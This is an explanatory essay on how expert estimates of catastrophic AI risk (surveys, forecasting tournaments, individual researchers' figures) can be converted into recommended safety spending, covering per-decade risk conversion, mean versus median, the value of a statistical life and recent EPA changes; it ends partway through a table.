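# From expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk to recommended safety spending, and how current budgets compare

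## What is needed to turn a risk estimate into a budget?

Many AI researchers and several heads of AI companies think there is some chance that advanced AI will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Economists and philosophers have used estimates of that chance to calculate how much society should spend on prevention, applying the same cost-benefit methods that governments use for road safety and air pollution. This mitigation spending covers resources used to lower the probability of catastrophe, rather than to make AI more capable.

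Their answers differ widely even when the starting probability is the same. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction over the next decade or so, and in his central case the best budget is 15.8% of national income every year. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also arrive at a risk of about 1%, but theirs is an American's chance of dying in a catastrophe within ten years. The AI items in the programme they urge the US government to adopt cost at most $10 billion over the decade, or about $1 billion a year. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson's (2026) profile of Jones's work for Stanford, so Jones's budget would be about $4.9 trillion a year, almost 5,000 times as much.

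A small part of that gap, a factor of about two, arises because Shulman and Thornley's 1% covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. AI alone contributes a little over half of it. The rest of the gap comes from how the probability is then used.

### The four inputs

Setting a budget requires a probability of catastrophe, a value for avoiding it, an estimate of the share of the risk that money can remove, and a figure for current spending.

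The probability has to cover a stated period. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over a century. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is about 1% per decade, so treating the 10% as a ten-year figure would overstate the risk tenfold. The probability also has to be a baseline risk, meaning the probability of catastrophe if nobody spends anything on mitigation. Experts who answer surveys usually take expected safety work into account, so the baseline risk may be higher than their estimates.

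Economists value avoided deaths using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total a population would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying by one in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is the VSL. The most a person or society would give up for a given reduction in risk is called their willingness to pay.

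How much risk the money removes is the hardest input to find. Jones splits it into the share of baseline risk that unlimited spending could remove (the avoidable share) and the fraction of that share that a given outlay removes (the effectiveness of spending). In his central case, he assumes that half the risk is avoidable and that spending one full year of GDP would remove half of the avoidable part, but he varies both assumptions widely. The economist Li Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that "Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard", where hazard is the chance of catastrophe per month. People even dispute whether more spending would lower the risk or raise it. One reader of an online post titled *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold) asked what the author had assumed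 about risk reduction per dollar. The reader also worried about a sudden $100 billion a year, since people in the field already accuse one another of making the risk worse.

We need to know current spending both to measure the shortfall and to work out whether the next dollar would fund the most promising projects or the less promising ones that remain after others have funded those.

### From a ceiling to a budget

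If a person faces a 1% risk of death and values their life at $10 million, removing the risk is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to them. That is more than a year's income in the United States, where GDP per person is about $86,000. Jones points out that this comparison sets one year's income against the value of all the years a person has left. Spread over twenty years, $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, a little under 6% of GDP per person.

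The $100,000 is the most one would pay to remove the whole risk. How much it makes sense to spend also depends on what is available to reduce the risk. If a $500 device removed it entirely, the right amount would be $500, or zero if nothing could reduce it. If only half the risk is avoidable, the maximum falls to $50,000, before accounting for how effective the spending would be.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that half the risk is avoidable and that every $1,000 per person removes half of whatever avoidable risk remains. This has the same shape as the curve in Jones's model, with invented numbers. (A percentage point is the unit for differences between probabilities; a fall from 1% to 0.9% is 0.1 percentage points.)

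| Outlay per person | Risk removed by this $1,000 (percentage points) | Worth at $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| First $1,000 | 0.25 | $25,000 |
| Second $1,000 | 0.125 | $12,500 |
| Third $1,000 | 0.063 | $6,250 |
| Fourth $1,000 | 0.031 | $3,125 |
| Fifth $1,000 | 0.016 | $1,563 |
| Sixth $1,000 | 0.008 | $781 |

The size of a budget should depend on the marginal return, which is the risk removed by the next dollar. The average return over all dollars spent can only show that the budget was better than spending nothing. Six instalments together buy about $49,000 of safety for $6,000, a return of eight to one, but the sixth costs more than it is worth, so spending should stop after the fifth.

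The best budget also depends on how effective safety spending is, even with the same 1% risk and $10 million value per life. If each $1,000 per person removes only 1% of the remaining avoidable risk, the first $1,000 brings a benefit worth $500, so the best budget is zero. If $10 per person is enough to halve the remaining avoidable risk, the best budget is about $120 per person, because little avoidable risk is left after that. For 330 million Americans over ten years, these budgets come to nothing and about $4 billion a year, compared with about $165 billion a year in the earlier case. The best budget is largest when safety work is moderately effective, and small when it is either very effective or nearly useless.

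Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best outlay on information security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. In the example above, where the expected loss is $100,000, that limit is $37,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their result to controls on AI systems that act on a user's behalf. The rule assumes that returns diminish smoothly, and it can fail when protection works only if bought in full. For example, a shield that costs $90,000 and removes the entire risk is worth buying.

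Jones's central figure is hard to reconcile with this. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $135,000 per person. By his own numbers, that is more than it would be worth to remove the whole risk, yet in his model the spending only lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. In the March 2025 version, he appears to compare the risk removed by ten years of spending with the consumption lost in one year. If so, part of the factor of 5,000 comes from that mismatch in time periods.

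Some published figures are only upper limits on what would be worth spending. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what a planner acting for humanity would pay to eliminate the risk. In one of their main cases, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The paper compares a world with the risk to a world without it, but does not estimate what eliminating the risk would cost. Its result is therefore good evidence that the stakes are high, but it cannot serve as a budget.

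### Judging a list and choosing a total

Jones also answers a different question from Shulman and Thornley, who draw up a list of measures and ask whether it is worth its cost. The list includes vaccine prototypes, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, steps to lower the risk of nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and judge that it would lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which they value at $646 billion or more to Americans. Dividing that value by the cost gives a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.6 on their cautious assumptions, and any ratio above one means the benefits exceed the cost.

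Passing the cost-benefit test doesn't show how much spending would be best. The $10 billion for AI is roughly what the AI items on the list would cost, and nobody in the chapter argues that another billion would be wasted. Almost all of the total budget goes to biological defences instead. By the chapter's valuation, the AI items would pay for themselves if they lowered the risk by about one part in 65,000. So a billion dollars a year is closer to a minimum than to a recommended limit.

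Jones looks for the optimal level of spending, where the last dollar brings exactly a dollar of benefit. To find it, he needs the entire curve that relates spending to risk. Shulman and Thornley need only one point on that curve. Their method requires less evidence but provides less information, and anyone who doubts that the whole curve can be known will find their method easier to defend.

### Which catastrophe, and which spending

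Writers on AI risk often switch between three kinds of disaster that require different calculations. Extinction risk is the probability that every human dies from a given cause within a stated period. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, which could happen if people survive but permanently lose control of the world. A global catastrophe kills a very large part of humanity, and Shulman and Thornley set the threshold at 5 billion deaths.

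The choice of outcome can change the probability a great deal. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at about 0.1%, and the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%. The first is lower because humanity might recover from such a war. The choice also changes how the probability converts into each person's risk of death. Extinction kills everyone, so a 1% chance of extinction is a 1% chance of death for each person. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five people in nine, and they multiply a risk of 1.85% per decade by that fraction to get a personal risk of about 1%.

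Permanent disempowerment is harder to value in dollars, because it need not kill anyone. The VSL measures what people pay to avoid dying, and no agency has set a price for living under the control of machines. Yet in surveys, AI researchers have given a single probability covering both extinction and "permanent and severe disempowerment". An analyst who multiplies that probability by $10 million per person values disempowerment the same as death. Some people would accept that value judgement, but the researchers were not asked to make it.

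"Safety spending" is just as loosely defined. In the narrow sense, it covers work aimed at catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Gan counts alignment, which tries to give models the aims their makers intend; interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings; and the testing of models for dangerous behaviour. The broad sense adds security, content moderation, product safety and general reliability. Growiec and Prettner draw a similar line within alignment. They define it as the fit between the goals of future, highly capable systems and human flourishing, and exclude the training that makes today's chatbots produce fewer unwanted answers. A recommendation based on the risk of extinction concerns narrow spending, so comparing it with a company's broad total will make the shortfall look smaller than it is. The line is hard to draw, though, because some research that makes a model safer also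 makes it more capable. Governance spending, on the public bodies, standards, audits and policy research that oversee developers, should be counted separately, but Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion combines it with safety research.

### Whose budget

Safety spending can be worthwhile for the world as a whole but too expensive for any one country. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, the United States should not fund it alone, because the benefits to its own citizens come to only $646 billion, but it would be worthwhile for a coalition of countries that shared the cost. Jones reasons about a representative person and does not specify who would pay, as Chevalier (2025) observes in *Existential AI risk*. Chevalier suggests that the natural extension is for each national government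 to pay on behalf of its own citizens. Each government would then have a reason to let the others pay, since a lower risk of extinction benefits everybody.

For an AI company the scarce resource is compute, the processing capacity used to train, study and run models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) therefore describes a company's budget in shares of compute. Its reference case assumes 50% for research on stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Extra safety work must take compute from one of the other two shares. The company gives up that compute, while most of the people the work protects are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Competition also discourages safety work, because each company can tell itself, as Jones put it to Gilson, that its own restraint would change nothing and that it may be safer than its rivals.

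Estimates of the best level of spending for the world are of little use to a donor, because private gifts are small compared with any of the totals above. A donor mainly needs an estimate of the marginal return, which is what the next million dollars would achieve given what companies, governments and other donors already fund.

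## What probability do experts give, and can it be used in a calculation?

The probabilities in budget calculations come from asking AI researchers, who know the technology, or forecasters with a good record on other subjects, because there are no past cases of extinction from AI from which to calculate the risk. The group averages range from under 1% to about 18%, partly because the groups were answering different questions.

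### The surveys and their results

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has polled AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading venues for AI research. To keep the survey short, the team put most questions to only a random subset of participants. It also gave different participants different versions of a question to see how much the wording mattered.

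In the general version of the question, which had no end date, 1,321 researchers gave the probability that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for another version, which covered only the next 100 years. There were three versions in all, each with a median of 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

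Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the participants gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Most participants (68%) thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, then removed people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The answers predate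 the models and accidents of 2025 and 2026.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) argued over the same questions for months. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century as near 3%, which is the usual figure for the experts. The superforecasters' median, usually quoted as 0.38%, was about an eighth of that, and the debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

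The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, whose results from May and June 2026 appear in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Panellists estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. They did this for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

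| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No end date | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No end date | 10% | 18.3% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | About 3% | – |
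| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | Death of over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% | – |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | Death of over 10% of people | By 2100 | 10% | – |

### Why the answers differ

The estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes. The AI researchers' 10% includes disempowerment, so nobody can say how much of it involves anyone dying. The tournament question covered only extinction. The panel's question includes disasters that kill one person in ten, so its estimates should be higher than those for extinction alone, but its estimates under slow progress are lower than the tournament experts' 3%.

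The difference matters when converting the answers into a personal risk of death. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills just over a tenth of humanity gives each person about a 0.1% risk of death. Avoiding it is therefore worth a tenth as much as avoiding a 1% chance of extinction. The panel's figures are consistent with anything between those two cases.

Wording also has large effects, which the AI Impacts surveys measure best on questions about dates. In 2023, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 round. The answer format also mattered. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put even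 odds 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who gave a probability for a given year. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge in a footnote that this kind of sensitivity gives "some reason to suspect these estimates".

The extinction answers look steadier, since all three versions of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%. AI Impacts offers this as evidence that the result does not depend on one particular wording. It is decent evidence about the wordings the team tried, but it cannot rule out a fault that every version would share. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complains that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence.

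People also have trouble with very small probabilities. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 100,000 should write 0.001%, but most people who want to say "very unlikely" will write 1%, which is a thousand times as much. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, changing only the answer format cut the general public's estimates of extinction risk by orders of magnitude. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but nobody has shown that they don't make the same mistake. Careless answers also push the mean up, because no answer can be below zero. If 95 out of 100 people answer 0% and five write 50% to mean "no idea", the mean is 2.5%.

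Who replies may also skew the results. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results on an online forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader put the response rate at 15% and argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. The survey team had compared response rates and found that most groups replied about equally often, but it could only compare researchers on things it could look up, which don't include worry about extinction. In the 2024 round, nine in ten of those invited did not reply. If they would have given 5% on average, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6%, a third of the published figure. There is no evidence that they would have, but the survey results don't rule it out.

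The survey could also be biased in the other direction. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the team drew its list from. Some staff who have spoken publicly give high numbers. In interviews recorded by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one in two, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are overrepresented.

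Someone who gives a high probability of extinction doesn't necessarily think about it much. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. A person can believe there is a 10% chance of disaster and still name a nearer problem first.

### From a century to a decade

Most estimates cover a century or "by 2100", while the budgets in question cover about ten years. To convert one into the other, an analyst usually assumes that the risk is the same in every decade. Humanity survives the century only if it survives each decade in turn, so the chance of surviving the century is the chance of surviving one decade multiplied by itself once for every decade. If R is the long-run risk and n the number of decades, the risk per decade is

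r = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n).

Shulman and Thornley apply this formula to Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% risk of catastrophe. The tenth root of 0.83 is 0.9815, so the risk per decade is 1.85%. They put an individual American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe within the decade at about 1%, which is five-ninths of 1.85%, less a small allowance for the 6.45% of today's Americans who will die of something else in that time.

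For small risks, dividing by ten gives nearly the same answer as the formula. The difference is larger for high risks. For a 50% risk over a century, the formula gives 6.7% per decade, while dividing by ten gives 5%.

The same conversion turns the 2023 survey's 100-year median of 5% into 0.5% per decade and its mean of 14.4% into 1.5%. Jones's central assumption of 1% for the next decade or so lies between them. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, his 1% is about twice the median respondent's estimate, although he describes his range of 0% to 2% as "relatively conservative" and it looks that way next to the raw survey figures. The widely quoted 18.3% can't be converted because the general question it comes from has no end date.

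Analysts need to check two other things before they use the formula, and the first is the estimate's end date. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whom Shulman and Thornley also cite, puts the existential risk from AI at more than 10% before 2070, which was about five decades away when he wrote. Spread evenly, that is at least 2.1% per decade, twice the 1.05% from Ord's figure, which covers a whole century.

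It also matters whether the estimate is conditional. Ord reached his 10% by multiplying a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. Growiec and Prettner point out that people use "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability of extinction from AI, both for the overall risk this century and for the risk once AI far beyond human ability exists. Using Ord's 20% in a budget calculation that calls for his 10% would double the estimated risk.

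The weakest part of the conversion is its assumption of a constant rate. Shulman and Thornley concede that the risk may be lower this decade than in later ones, because the most dangerous period for AI and pandemics could be more than ten years away. They add that humanity will probably be better prepared by then, which partly offsets the greater danger.

Many people inside AI companies now think the dangerous period is close. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). That is about ten times the rate from spreading Ord's 10% evenly over a century. If a 10% risk recurred every decade, humanity would have a 65% chance of extinction within 100 years. Hubinger more likely thinks the next decade is unusually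 dangerous, and on that view it would be a mistake to spread the risk evenly.

The researchers' own dates allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. In the 2024 survey they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. If the risk over the century is 10% and all of it comes when such machines arrive, at least half of it, or 5%, falls in the first 18 years or so. That is about 2.8% per decade, nearly three times the constant-rate figure.

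The 2026 panel's forecasts allow a more direct check because they cover three dates. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. With slow progress, the figures were 0.08%, 1% and 2%. Counting from mid-2026 to the end of each forecast year, these forecasts imply the following rates per decade.

| Period | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
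|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Constant rate, from the 2100 figure alone | 0.3% | 1.4% |

These figures are rounded medians, perhaps from different people at each date, so the pattern is only approximate. With rapid progress, the risk in the next few decades is about twice what it is after 2050, and the constant rate understates the risk in the coming decade by about a third. The slow and rapid columns differ by a factor of four or more, so for this panel, at least, the choice of scenario matters far more than how the risk changes over time. A single figure therefore requires a judgment about how likely rapid progress is.

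### Mean or median

In the 2023 survey, the mean answer was three times the median, so an expected loss (the probability of a loss multiplied by its size) is three times as large when calculated from the mean. Newspapers tend to quote the median because a few extreme answers can't move it, but the mean is the better choice for calculating an expected loss.

Suppose ten experts seem equally credible, and nine say the risk of catastrophe is 1% while one says 50%. Someone who can't tell which of them is right should allow a one-in-ten chance that the risk is 50%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 5.9%, the mean of the ten estimates. The median is 1%, and it would still be 1% if the tenth expert had said 2% or 99%.

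The same reasoning holds in Jones's model, where the risk remaining after any given amount of spending is proportional to the baseline risk. A planner who thinks the baseline is equally likely to be 0% or 2% should spend as if it were 1%, as long as the effectiveness of safety spending doesn't depend on which baseline is correct.

An economist who uses the mean, though, relies heavily on a minority of high answers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%. The half of the researchers who gave less than 10% contributed at most about 2.7 percentage points to the mean of 18.2%. The quarter who gave 25% or more contributed at least 9 points, about half the total.

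An average of probabilities barely changes when one expert's estimate moves from a negligible risk to a small one, although many of the people at the low end care most about that difference. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun are at opposite ends of the list, with estimates of 99.9% and less than 0.01%. Their average is about 50%. If LeCun raised his estimate more than a hundredfold, to 1%, the average would rise by half a point. If Yampolskiy lowered his to 50%, it would fall by 25 points.

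So the case for the mean depends on weighting everyone equally, which one can reasonably dispute. Giving more weight to people with a proven forecasting record would move the estimate towards that of the superforecasters, well below 1% for the century, while giving more weight to people who work on the newest models might move it above 10%. We can't determine which group knows more by choosing a rule for combining their answers.

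The high answers may also come from people who doubt that money would help. Someone who puts extinction at 95% presumably expects most safety work to fail. If so, the high answers raise the mean risk more than they raise the avoidable risk, which is the only part worth paying to reduce. To account for this, a survey would have to ask each person for both the risk and the share of it that spending could remove.

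### The safety work that respondents already expect

Jones's 1% is a baseline risk, whereas the AI Impacts researchers estimated how likely the outcome was, presumably allowing for the safety research, regulation and caution they expect.

The panel's written comments support this. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, so they lowered their estimates. A reader of Hanania's essay made the same point about optimists in general: some may give low estimates because they expect governments to ban or curb the technology. If so, citing those estimates as a reason not to act would be circular.

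If a respondent expects precautions to remove a share m of the risk and reports what is left, the baseline risk is the reported figure divided by 1 − m. A reported 5% means a baseline of 10% if the respondent expects precautions to remove half the risk, and 50% if they expect nine-tenths to be removed. The surveys did not ask for m, so readers cannot calculate the baseline from the published results.

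One attempt to get closer to a baseline is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which put the 2023 question to the audience at a Harvard event, with an added note that made it about "unimpeded" AI development. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the AI researchers who answered the original question. But the audience had chosen to come to a talk about AI risk, answered more than two years later, and picked from ranges instead of writing a number. The paper lists all of these as possible reasons for the gap, and its data cannot separate their effects from that of the added note.

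A study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative produced estimates with and without extra precautions. As IDM describes it, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds in late 2025 and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. With cost-effective mitigation, the estimates fell for every risk, and only five stayed above 10%. Setting a budget requires this kind of comparison, but the study's percentages can't be used as estimates of extinction risk. Its definition of a catastrophe starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and also includes severe damage to democracy or privacy.

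An analyst who has only an ordinary survey figure can still use it by treating it as the risk that remains after the safety work people expect. A budget calculated from that figure is then in addition to spending on the expected work. Reading the budget as total safety spending would count the expected precautions twice, once in the probability and again in the budget.

### Can such numbers guide policy at all?

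Some critics think the estimates have a deeper problem that no conversion could fix. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that a figure like 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim without data behind it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be something people can prove or disprove.

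The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most detailed version of this objection in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that governments must justify the burdens they impose on people, and that a probability can support that justification if it comes from one of three sources. The first is past frequencies, which insurers use to estimate the risk of car accidents, but there is no set of similar cases for extinction by AI. The second is a tested theory, which astronomers use to estimate the chance of an asteroid strike, but there is no such theory of how AI would cause extinction. The third is the judgement of people with a proven record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this record does not carry over to extinction by AI, because forecasters show skill on questions that, unlike this one, resolve within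 a year or two and resemble earlier events.

They add that the usual ways of scoring forecasters barely penalize mistakes about rare events. A forecaster might give a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters whose true chance is one in 10,000. Most likely none of them will happen. But even if 1% were correct, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none, so the result is only weak evidence against an estimate that is 100 times too high. It would take about 300 such questions, with no disasters, to provide strong evidence that the estimate was too high. Nobody has 300 resolved forecasts about the end of the world or similar events.

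I find it hard to see a good answer to this as an argument about precision.

The tournament's experts and superforecasters still disagreed after months of debate, and more surveys of the same kind are unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

The usual reply is that a decision rarely needs precision. For their conclusions, Shulman and Thornley write, "It often suffices that the risks exceed some low value." A reader of Hanania's essay thought a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction called for much the same policy because both are far too high. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also defends subjective estimates as a legitimate input to policy, while accepting that nobody has access to an objective probability.

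How well the reply works depends on the price of the measure. Suppose a $10 billion programme would remove one-hundredth of the extinction risk to 330 million Americans, with each life valued at $10 million. The programme is worth buying if that risk is above 0.03% per decade. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 comes to about 0.05% per decade at a constant rate, which is just above the threshold. The experts' 3% comes to about 0.4% per decade, which is far above it.

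If the same programme cost $100 billion, it would be justified only if the risk were at least 0.3% per decade. It would still be justified on the experts' estimate, but not on the superforecasters'. At $1 trillion the threshold is 3%, which is higher than any of the converted survey figures but lower than Hubinger's 10%. Whether to fund a programme of that size therefore depends on which estimate is right, a disagreement that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can resolve.

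The two sides disagree less about cheap measures than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, and a measure that is worth its cost at a risk of 0.05% per decade is worth it across most of that range. But the threshold also assumes that the programme removes one-hundredth of the risk. If it removes only a thousandth, every threshold rises tenfold, and the $10 billion programme also fails at the superforecasters' estimate.

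## What is it worth to avoid a risk of death to everyone?

The thresholds above value each American life at $10 million. Economists derive such figures by studying people who face small, individual risks of death at work or on the road. An AI catastrophe would be a larger risk and would affect everyone at once, so the same figure may not apply.

### How economists price a small risk

US agencies estimate the VSL mainly from wages, as Shulman and Thornley explain. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one kills an extra worker in every 10,000 each year and pays $1,420 a year more. Together, 10,000 workers in the more dangerous job accept an extra $14.2 million a year for one additional expected death, so the VSL is $14.2 million. None of them agreed to die for that sum, and Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* says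 the VSL is "emphatically not the value of a human life".

Jobs differ in more than danger, so analysts have to separate the pay for danger from the pay for skill, discomfort and location. They also have to assume that workers know the risks. People who take dangerous jobs probably mind danger less than others do, in which case their wages understate what an average person would want. Other studies look at what people spend on bicycle helmets, smoke alarms and airbags.

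European agencies tend to ask people directly what they would pay for a small reduction in risk. These surveys can cover risks that no job or product carries, but respondents never have to pay the amounts they state.

The $14.2 million is the current American figure for road safety. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives it for 2025. It has risen from $9.1 million for 2012 because the department adjusts the VSL for prices and real incomes. Both of the main budget calculations use lower figures, with Jones using $10 million and Shulman and Thornley's cautious case using $7 million, the bottom of the department's range for 2021. British transport officials use roughly £2 million for each road death prevented, about a fifth of the American figure. Lower British incomes explain part of that gap, since richer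 people pay more for the same safety, and the difference in method may explain some of the rest.

A single figure for everyone also ignores age, although a catastrophe would kill infants and people in their nineties alike. The alternative is to price each year of life. The economist Kip Viscusi uses labour-market data to estimate that a year is worth between $600,000 and $800,000 at a 3% interest rate, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026). Forty more years of life would then be worth about $14 million to $18 million today. Analysts of American health care often use $50,000 for a year in good health, a twelfth of Viscusi's lower figure. Shulman and Thornley object that this threshold has no particular justification and that nobody has updated it properly since the mid-1990s.

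### Whether US agencies still price deaths

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. It announced the change in its analysis of a rule for gas turbines. According to Resources for the Future, the EPA said earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". The agency said it would resume once it had enough confidence in its models.

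National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) reports that the EPA's analysis for repealing a mercury rule gave a figure for industry's cost savings but none for any health benefit. Environmental groups and several states have challenged the repeal in court. Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026), a critical account, lists similar decisions on vehicles, power plants and wood products, and says the agency no longer estimates how many lives its rules save. Viscusi, who helped develop the federal method of pricing health risks, called a value of zero for expected lives saved "unprecedented", according to Carrier Management (2026).

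The change has not spread to the whole government, since the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million figure took effect two months after the turbine rule. But the EPA's reasoning would defeat any official case for AI safety spending. Researchers have studied the link between fine particles and early death for decades, and the agency used to publish ranges and sensitivity tests along with its central estimates. If those benefits are too uncertain to count, the benefits of alignment research certainly are. The costs would still count in full. Resources for the Future objects to this unequal treatment in the turbine analysis, which gives six lines to uncertainty about costs but does not conclude that they are too uncertain to count.

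### When the risk is large

The VSL is a price for small changes in risk, and people cannot keep paying at that rate as the risk grows. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death does not have the $5 million that avoiding a 1-in-2 chance would cost at the same rate.

Jones's assumptions make it possible to estimate where the rate breaks down. He values an average American's remaining life at about 180 times annual consumption, which was $56,000 per person in 2023, and he assumes that each further dollar a person gives up hurts more than the last. Suppose that person gives up a share s of consumption every year for ten years to remove a risk of death δ. Leaving aside growth and discounting, the most they would give up satisfies

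10 × s / (1 − s) = 180 × δ.

The left side is the enjoyment lost over ten years and the right side is the expected value of the life saved, both measured in years of consumption. If the payment lasts only one year, the 10 becomes a 1.

| Risk removed | At $10 million per life | Most a person would pay in one year | Most a person would pay over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $990 | $1,000 |
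| 0.1% | $10,000 | $8,500 | $9,900 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $36,000 | $85,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $53,000 | $360,000 |

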